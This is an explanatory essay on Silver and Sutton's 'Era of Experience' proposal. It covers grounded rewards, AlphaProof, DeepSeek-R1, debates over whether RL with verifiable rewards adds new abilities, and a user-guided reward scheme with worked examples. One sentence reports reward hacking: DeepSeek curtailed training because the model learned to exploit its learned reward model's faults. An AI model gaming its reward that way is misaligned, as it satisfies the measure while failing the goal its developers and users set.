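# Grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience" proposal

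## The 2025 proposal and the reinforcement learning behind it

In April 2025, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Agents are programs that take actions over time and respond to what follows. Most leading AI systems at the time learned by imitating text that people had written, and then by adjusting to people's opinions of their answers. Under the proposal, an agent giving health advice would learn from the user's heart rate and sleep over the following weeks, without needing an expert to rate the advice beforehand. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to surpass people in many fields, and they called the transition imminent.

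Silver and Sutton have both spent their careers on reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. He also founded the University of Alberta's reinforcement learning laboratory, as Cole recounts in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). Silver, once Sutton's student, was among the first employees of the AI company DeepMind. He played a central part in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Kahn writes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026) that Silver has a reputation as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic advocates.

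The paper is eight pages long and reports no new experiments, so its case rests on argument and the record of earlier systems. It is a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. In April 2025, Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* described the book as forthcoming, and in December 2026 there was still no sign of it in print. Sutton also presented the argument at the annual conference of Amii, the Alberta institute, in his first large public talk after the Turing Award. Amii's recording of the talk is titled *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

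### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward, a technical term that doesn't imply pleasure. For a chess program, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends.

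Training aims at the long run. The quantity it pushes up is the return, which is the total of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Suppose a fitness assistant can suggest a hard plan or an easy one, each lasting three steps. The hard plan brings rewards of −1, 2 and 5, because the user is sore at first and fitter afterwards. The easy plan brings 1, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9 the returns are:

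Hard plan: −1 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.81 × 5) = 4.85

Easy plan: 1 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.81 × 1) = 2.71

Training therefore favours the hard plan, despite its bad start. If γ, the weight on future rewards, is lowered to 0.2, the returns become −0.4 for the hard plan and 1.24 for the easy one. Training then favours the easy plan, although the rewards haven't changed.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return. This is hard when a reward arrives long after the action that led to it. Most agents therefore also learn a value function, which predicts the return they will get from a given situation. A chess program with a good value function can estimate how promising a position is without playing the game out.

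An agent can learn to predict a return before it has finished collecting it, because the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. In the example, the return from the second step of the hard plan is 2 + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5, and −1 + (0.9 × 6.5) gives 4.85 again. The agent can therefore test one prediction against the next. Suppose it predicted 4 at the start of the hard plan, then received −1, and now predicts 6.5 for what remains. The reward and the new prediction imply 4.85, so the old prediction was 0.85 too low, and the agent raises it by some fraction of the gap. With a fraction of one tenth, the prediction moves from 4 to 4.085. Sutton published this method, temporal difference learning, in 1988, and a backgammon program that used it reached master level in the 1990s. The method matters to the 2025 proposal because an agent that runs for years has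 no end point at which to add up its rewards.

Exploration and planning also recur in the paper. An agent that always repeats the best action it knows will miss better ones, so it has to explore. It can also learn a model of its environment, which predicts what each action would lead to, and plan by using the model to compare actions before taking any of them.

Reinforcement learning does not specify where the reward comes from. The rules supply it in a game, but elsewhere somebody has to choose it. Most of the dispute over the proposal is about that choice.

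### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI history into periods by where the learning material came from. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning systems practised in games and other simulators, where they could play a huge number of rounds and always get a clear score. They equalled or beat people at Go, chess, poker and the video game StarCraft II, and learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. The method did not carry over from these closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, to open-ended real problems, which offer many possible rewards, none obviously the right one.

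Large language models brought the era of human data. In pretraining, such a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and so picks up much of what people have written. It is then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. Kahn notes that the feedback is sometimes only a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

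Silver and Sutton concede that this approach achieved a great deal, since a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, which no game-playing program could do. But they think the field gave up the capacity to discover. Imitation cannot supply a theorem that nobody has proved, and raters will not reward a strategy if they fail to see its merit. Kahn illustrates this with move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the win. Raters judging it when it was played might well have marked it down. The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because a game of Go produces an undisputed winner within hours, and few goals in ordinary life have such a quick and clear result.

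Silver and Sutton also claim that good human data is running out and that progress from supervised learning (learning from examples with the answers given) is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for either claim. The argument about discovery does not depend on these claims, since human judgement would still set a ceiling however much text remained.

Silver and Sutton intend the era of experience to combine the breadth of language models with the discoveries of the game-playing systems. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more through trial and error against the checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese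 company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a language model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when they gave it the right incentives instead of teaching it the steps.

Both examples come from work where a machine can verify an answer almost at once. They are good evidence that a system can surpass its human examples through practice when checking answers is easy and reliable, but weaker evidence about health or the climate, two of the uses Silver and Sutton have in mind, because results there come late and have many causes.

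### Four features of the third era

The first change from present language models is that an agent would have a single stream of experience, a continuing sequence of actions, observations and rewards with no resets between tasks. A chatbot typically carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next and aims only at a good answer in the current one. With a stream, a language tutor could follow a pupil for years and adjust its methods as gaps in the pupil's knowledge appeared. A science agent could work for years on a new material, taking steps that bring no benefit, or even do some harm, in the short term.

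Sutton regards this as the ordinary way to think about minds. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, all learning is continual. Continual learning is still an engineering problem for neural networks. A network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned from the old, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. An agent with years of experience would be useless if learning from the latest month erased what it had learned before. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and points to the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed.

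A chatbot only exchanges text with a person, whereas an animal acts on the world and perceives it through its muscles and senses, which it also uses to communicate with other animals. Silver and Sutton want agents with similarly rich actions and observations, such as running code, operating a computer through the same screen a person would use, reading environmental sensors, and steering a telescope or a laboratory robot. In April 2025, they could cite a first wave of prototypes that operated computers, including OpenAI's Operator.

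The rewards would also be grounded, meaning that they would come from the results of the agent's actions, including people's reports of those results. RLHF instead relies on ratings that people give before any consequences are known.

The proposal's last change is to planning. Language models reason by writing out intermediate steps in words, and much of their training has rewarded steps that resemble human ones. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They also expect an agent that imitates human reasoning to inherit its mistakes. They suggest that an agent trained on the expert thinking of 5,000 years ago would explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on that of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one view to the next by interacting with the world, through experiments and their results.

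Silver and Sutton's remedy is a world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions, including the reward. A health assistant deciding whether to suggest a local gym or a health podcast would predict how each suggestion would affect the user's sleep and heart rate, then compare the predictions. If they turned out wrong, it would correct the model. An agent could still use a language model's reasoning in this process. Silver and Sutton accept that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder for people to interpret.

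All of this needs a reward, a number to predict and increase. In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues suggested that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. Silver and Sutton drew on this hypothesis in 2025 to suggest that even one grounded signal, optimised very effectively, may be enough to produce broad capability, because a simple goal in a complex environment often demands many skills.

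A capable agent is not necessarily useful to a particular person, and an agent with one fixed reward would be hard to direct. "Era of Experience" therefore sketches a scheme in which the user's feedback adjusts the reward while the agent trains on it.

### What the authors did next

Within fifteen months of the paper, both authors had their own companies. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. The company raised $1.1 billion on April 27 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Cooley. It was Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) up to then. By September the company had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Four of them had worked with Silver at DeepMind, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence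 adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep* (2026), and one of the four, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning.

Ineffable's plan goes further than the paper. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, describes a system with no pretraining and no human data. AlphaProof, by contrast, started from a hundred thousand human proofs. Huang and Lin cite as precedent AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 once DeepMind removed the human games. The result is striking, but Go is a game whose rules the programmers could write down in full.

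Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab in July 2026 when they left Keen Technologies, the AI firm of the programmer John Carmack. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. In November, Javed announced a funding round led jointly by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, according to Cole's *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026). The amount is undisclosed.

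Sutton seems to have grown less satisfied with existing tools. In the 2025 paper, he and Silver wrote that they believed current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. In the post announcing Oak Lab, which Cole quotes, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for fundamentally new ideas.

The two companies may also differ over where experience should come from. Huang and Lin describe Silver's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a constructed environment. Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as long as it runs. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview.

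## Grounded reward and human prejudgement

Silver and Sutton distinguish human prejudgement from grounded reward by whether somebody judges the agent's action before or after it has consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it supplies prejudgement, because nobody has baked the cake yet. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is also giving an opinion, but it counts as a grounded reward because it responds to a consequence of the agent's advice. A user's report of tiredness after exercise, or of the pain of a headache, is grounded in the same way. Silver and Sutton compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

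A grounded reward depends on what happens in the environment after the agent acts. Taken literally, this definition also covers human prejudgements, because the rater is part of the environment and gives the rating after the agent has acted. The definition works only once somebody has named the outcome that the goal is about, so the same kind of rating can be grounded for one goal and a prejudgement for another. A reader's rating of a joke is grounded if the goal is to make the reader laugh, but if the goal is a good cake, rating the recipe before anyone has baked the cake is a prejudgement.

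Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use "grounding" more loosely, to mean the way symbols gain meaning from things outside themselves. They count reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, since people's preferences give the model an external standard of better and worse. Silver and Sutton treat the same method as the standard example of an ungrounded reward.

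### Six hard cases

Whether a reward is grounded depends only on whether the signal comes after the outcome. A grounded signal can come from a person or a machine, and it can fail to measure what the user wanted.

| Signal, and a goal it might serve | What produces it | Does it follow the outcome? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results, for a Spanish tutor | An examiner | Yes, the pupil has had the lessons | Ordinary conversation |
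| Likes, for a recipe | Readers | Only if they have baked it | Whether the cake is good |
| Unit tests, for a program | A computer that runs the program | Yes, for the inputs in the tests | Faults on other inputs |
| A proof checker, for a theorem | A program | Yes, it checks the finished proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| A materials simulator, for a stronger alloy | A program | No, nobody has made the alloy | Physics that the simulator leaves out |
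| A language model as judge, for a recipe | A language model | No, nobody has eaten the cake | How the cake tastes |

When an agent tutors a pupil, the examiner judges the pupil's answers, which are a consequence of the agent's lessons. If the agent sat the exam itself, the same marks would be ratings of its own actions. Likes are harder to classify. Silver and Sutton list them among grounded signals, but a like under a recipe may come from someone who baked the cake or from someone who admired the photograph, and both add the same amount to the count.

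Unit tests are short checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct results. People write the tests in advance, using their judgement about what any correct program must do. The reward for a particular program still depends on what happens when the computer runs it.

An answer key is harder to classify. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its final answer to a maths problem matched the known one. Silver and Sutton cite this work as an early success of learning from experience, but elsewhere in "Era of Experience" they say that training a model to match experts' answers belongs to the era of human data. An answer key does limit results, because it can't reward a correct answer that its compilers got wrong, but it lets the model reach the answer by any method.

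A proof checker gives the cleanest signal of the six, but what it measures is still an open question. AlphaProof's checker works on statements in a formal language called Lean. Most mathematical problems exist only in ordinary language, so a person or a system has to translate them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that their system correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. If a problem is mistranslated, a valid Lean proof proves a different statement from the one intended. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because the system could practise on any well-formed statement. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand.

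Silver and Sutton also count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, which seems to stretch their definition. The simulator predicts an alloy's strength from physics that people programmed into it, and the alloy may not exist. Its predictions are only as reliable as the past measurements behind them. *Grounded* would fit better if engineers regularly made and measured some of the alloys, then used the results to correct the simulator. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI research, where testing a proposal means paying for a training run. A learned predictor estimates the gain from each proposal, and that estimate serves as the reward. Selected real runs keep the predictor calibrated.

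A language model that replaces the human expert still judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. For general questions, Guo and colleagues had their earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. They queried it four times for each pair, randomly varied the order of the answers and averaged the verdicts. They then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs. No person rated these answers, and the verdicts were not based on the results of using them. By contrast, a language model that read reports from people who had eaten the food and turned them into a score would only be passing on a grounded signal.

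### The ceiling argument

Silver and Sutton object to prejudgement mainly because it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an agent can achieve. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training makes an agent more likely to take actions that earn high reward.
2. If the reward is an advance rating, an action earns high reward only when the rater thinks well of it.
3. Some actions would turn out better than raters expect.
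4. Training on ratings therefore steers the agent away from those actions, however good their results would have been.

Suppose an agent can suggest a classic sponge or an olive oil cake with rosemary. An expert who reads the recipes gives the sponge 8 out of 10 and the olive oil cake 4. People who eat the cakes give the sponge 6 on average and the olive oil cake 8. If p is the probability that the agent suggests the olive oil cake, then:

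Average expert rating = 8 − 4p

Average eater's report = 6 + 2p

An agent that starts with p at one half earns 6 from the expert and 7 from the eaters. Training on the expert's ratings pushes p towards 0, which raises the expert's score to 8 and lowers the eaters' score to 6. The measured reward rises at every step while the cakes get worse. Training on the eaters' reports instead pushes p towards 1 and raises their score to 8.

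The expert in this example is forecasting, which is the job of a value function. Silver and Sutton make this connection too, writing that reinforcement learning from human feedback put experts in place of machine-estimated values. Forecasting is fine in itself, and an agent that learns from eaters will also forecast how much people will like a new recipe. But nothing in the training corrects the expert's forecast the way later reports correct the agent's.

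The argument is sound as far as it goes, but agents can surpass their raters to some extent. People can recognise a good joke or an elegant proof that they could never have produced, so an agent trained on their ratings can outperform them, up to the limit of what they can recognise. Experts also draw on past results, as when a pastry chef judges a recipe after making thousands of cakes. Ratings should therefore be most reliable for variations on familiar things and least reliable for departures from them. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover such departures, so the argument is strongest in the cases that matter most to their proposal. One advantage of advance ratings, not apparent from the cake example, is that a rater can reject a dangerous suggestion before anyone follows it.

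Grounded rewards are also limited, because people can only report on cakes that the agent suggests. If p starts at 0, the agent never suggests the olive oil cake, so the eaters' preference for it can't affect the training and the agent will keep suggesting sponge.

### Games, proofs and answer keys

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with each game's result as its reward. Sutton, a chess player, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that he was impressed by how AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position and plays on for a long time without them. A rater who counted pieces would have marked those moves down. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

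AlphaZero shows what a grounded reward allows, but it doesn't test the ceiling argument directly, because its predecessors did not learn from human ratings either. People can contribute to training by giving examples to imitate or by judging results, and the two are easy to confuse. AlphaGo started from human games but took its reward from winning, and it still found the unexpected move 37, so the human examples did not confine it to human strategies. The higher Elo rating of AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, suggests that those examples may have made AlphaGo somewhat weaker.

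In *The Era of Experience*, a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, Silver (2025) again used AlphaZero and AlphaProof as examples, and added DiscoRL, a system that discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any people had designed. AlphaProof is the most fully documented of these systems outside games. According to Hubert and colleagues, its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. It then imitated about 300,000 proof steps from a library of human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning began only after that, on about 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language.

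At each step, AlphaProof observes what remains to be proved and picks a tactic, a short command that transforms the problem. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so a 12-step proof returns −12 and shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a problem into independent parts, only the longest part counts towards the return, so parts of 5 and 9 steps return −9 rather than −14. This encourages the system to split problems evenly. The designers used their judgement to set these rules, but not to assess individual proofs. Lean checked whether each proof was valid, and the network learned only from attempts that ended in a verified proof or disproof.

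Performance on problems outside the training set rose throughout this phase, starting from the level reached by imitation. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of gold. AlphaProof took two to three days per problem, far longer than contestants get, and solved neither combinatorics problem. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones.

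DeepSeek's experiment used a simpler reward, which depended only on whether the answer matched the answer key and was in the required format. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained language model, without first training it on human examples of reasoning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without having seen examples chosen to teach this.

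The model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and wrote poorly. To make the finished DeepSeek-R1, the researchers brought back human examples and rewards based on preferences. The score on the same mathematics examination rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often users would prefer a model's answers, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. In this case, training on checkable answers produced nearly all of the model's skill at mathematics but hardly any of its skill at writing.

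### New abilities or sharper ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer a model gives during training. In April 2025, the month of Silver and Sutton's paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

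Before training, a model might solve one of two test problems in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. Its average single-attempt score is 6%, but in 256 attempts it would almost surely solve each problem at least once (the chance for the harder one is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%), so pass@256 is close to 100%. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 80% and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero, the single-attempt score rises to 40% because the model solves the easier problem more reliably, but pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the harder one.

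Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have explained this result, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the original model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did add abilities. That finding is uncomfortable for Silver and Sutton because distillation is a form of imitation.

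The arithmetic of the training explains much of this. In the usual algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the training signal for each attempt is:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempts get a signal of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model shifts towards what worked. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every signal is zero. As in the olive oil cake example, the reward can't favour something the agent never tried. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such sets of attempts zero-advantage groups, and point out that the model learns nothing from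 the problems it most needs to learn from.

Cai and colleagues found a remedy that combines grounded reward with a small amount of imitation. In each of three rounds, they identified the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5 points.

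Experiments on combining skills give similar results, with some disagreement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable subtasks lets a model produce reasoning that the original model never produced. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Their trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, and puzzles whose solutions had structures absent from training. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero on most tasks that called for a new strategy.

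Two controlled studies suggest why the results differ. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples with two linked parts learned to handle three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that had the individual skills but had not seen such examples did not improve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains of up to 42% in pass@128 when the training problems were slightly beyond what the model had already learned, and none when they were too easy or too hard.

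The dispute is still open. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concluded that the training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. But most of the evidence fits a middle position, in which grounded rewards can strengthen an ability the model already has to some degree but rarely create a new one. AlphaProof's designers met the same obstacle with the hardest Olympiad problems, so they had the system practise on hundreds of thousands of generated variants of each problem, many of them simpler. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest trying longer training and repeated interaction with an environment, which is close to what Silver and Sutton propose.

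These experiments used fairly small models, and results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the sceptical view. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a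 note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

A system built on human text can evidently prove what no person had proved. Silver and Sutton never denied this. They claimed that imitation *in isolation* would fall short, and AlphaProof too began with human proofs. The Riemann result also fits the ceiling argument, because Lean's check of the proof did not depend on any expert liking the approach. The result does not show how much the success owed to pretraining, to reinforcement learning or to Alpöge. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

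### Whether to start from a language model

Sutton takes a stronger position than the joint paper. In an interview with him, Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a reasonable set of initial guesses, so the model gets some answers right and can then improve through experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and that a language model has no truth to check its beliefs against because nothing in its training defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton also denied that predicting the next word is a goal, since the prediction changes nothing in the world.

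Patel replied that a model that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is different because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from it.

Patel then asked why experiential learning shouldn't begin with a language model. Sutton drew on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become psychologically attached to it.

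Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but saw such copying as a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals.

Patel has the stronger argument about where an agent should start. He wants a prior because an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward for success, and the zero signal from a group of failed attempts shows this precisely. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining on text and code an essential foundation for AlphaProof. Sutton's complaint about missing truth applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, but it no longer applies once a checker or a measured outcome supplies the reward. His historical argument is harder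 to dismiss, because AlphaGo Zero did better without human games and the same may one day hold for mathematics. But a Go program that plays at random against itself still wins about half its games, so it has successes to learn from at the start, while random strings of Lean commands would almost never prove an interesting theorem.

His distinction between mathematics and the physical world also still holds after the results of 2026. A Lean proof is right or wrong regardless of what happens outside the computer, and the checker can test millions of attempts without waiting for a physical result.

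### Work without an automatic signal

Silver and Sutton write that agents connected to the world will have "no shortage of grounded signals", and list costs, sales, exam results, crop yields and dozens more. These signals are abundant, but a task needs one that bears on whether it went well. The quality of a lawyer's contract summary may become clear only in a dispute years later, or never, and sales figures and heart rates don't help to judge it.

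Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into this problem with writing. They found no reliable reward for it, so they used human annotation to create examples and limited reinforcement learning on such tasks to a few hundred steps, because longer training against a learned reward model taught the system to exploit the model's faults. They also made little use of reinforcement learning for larger software engineering tasks, which can be checked but take too long to check.

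Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe the general difficulty as the absence of an "automatic oracle" that would show which of an agent's actions achieved the user's purpose. The agent collects plenty of experience as it works, but that experience doesn't include this information. Their system therefore learns from what users do next. When a programmer at Tencent Cloud received a code suggestion, the system recorded the text before and after the place where the code would go, then waited for the programmer to finish editing there. A second language model cut the resulting code to a suitable length, and the system used it as a training example. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

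This mixes the two kinds of training. The programmer actually uses the suggestion and has to deal with the result, so their reaction is closer to the outcome than an outside expert's rating would be. Yet the model learns by imitating the corrected code, and programmers usually accept or correct a line before it has run in a finished product. Crashes, complaints and running costs are better grounded, but they come later and can rarely be traced to a single line. Somebody would also still have to decide how much each of them should count.

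## How a user's goal would be turned into a reward

Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's feedback determine how much each grounded signal counts toward the reward. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate would not help someone learn Spanish, and no single signal measures a goal as broad as fitness. They therefore want one agent whose reward can change with the user's goal. They present this as a sketch and say other approaches may also work.

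### From a stated goal to a number

The scheme centres on a user-guided reward function, which could be a neural network. It takes in the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment and outputs one number, the reward. The process runs as follows:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. The network selects relevant signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and combines them into a reward. For "help me learn Spanish", it might simply return the user's exam results.
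3. The agent acts, and changes its policy to increase the return from that reward.
4. After a while, the user reports how satisfied they are.
5. A training procedure uses the report to adjust the network, so that the same readings now produce different rewards. The agent then goes on learning from the new rewards.

Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning in this way. For example, a wearable device takes readings all day, while the user might answer one question a week. The user has to try the advice before answering, because a rating given beforehand would bring prejudgement back at the top level of the scheme and again limit how good the agent could become.

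### A week of fitness readings

Silver and Sutton name the three fitness signals but don't work through an example. The simplest reward function for them is a weighted sum. Suppose the user normally has a resting heart rate of 66 beats per minute, sleeps seven hours and takes 6,000 steps a day. The reward for a day could be:

r = w₁h + w₂s + w₃k

Here h is the number of beats per minute below 66, s is the hours of sleep above seven, and k is the thousands of steps above 6,000. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ start at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The agent suggests a demanding plan of early runs and long evening walks, and the week goes like this:

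| Day | Resting heart rate | Hours of sleep | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 66 | 6.5 | 9,000 |
| Tuesday | 66 | 6.5 | 10,000 |
| Wednesday | 65 | 6.5 | 11,000 |
| Thursday | 65 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Friday | 64 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Saturday | 64 | 5.5 | 13,000 |
| Sunday | 65 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Average | 65 | 6 | 11,000 |

On average, h is 1, s is −1 and k is 5. A lighter plan that the agent tried earlier averaged 65 beats, 7.5 hours and 8,000 steps, so its values are 1, 0.5 and 2. The average daily rewards are:

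Demanding plan: (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) + (0.5 × 5) = 2.6

Lighter plan: (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.4

Training favours the demanding plan. On Sunday evening the user complains of exhaustion and gives a satisfaction score of 3 out of 10. Suppose the weights then change to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1:

Demanding plan: 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2

Lighter plan: 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8

Training now favours the lighter plan, although nobody has told the agent which plan to suggest.

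This revision relied on knowing that exhaustion is related to sleep, which can't be inferred from a score of 3. If the weights had changed to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, the demanding plan would have earned 1.4 and the lighter one 1.1, and the agent would have kept the plan that wore the user out. A network that could read the complaint itself might choose better weights, but it would need general knowledge about tiredness, presumably from a language model trained on human text. The starting weights would need another source, since they are set before the user has complained.

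### Two nested optimisations

Silver and Sutton describe this as a bi-level, or two-level, optimisation. They give no formula, but their description corresponds to:

Inner level: θ\*(φ) = the θ that maximises E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where rₜ = R_φ(xₜ)

Outer level: φ\* = the φ that maximises E[u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …] when the agent follows the policy θ\*(φ)

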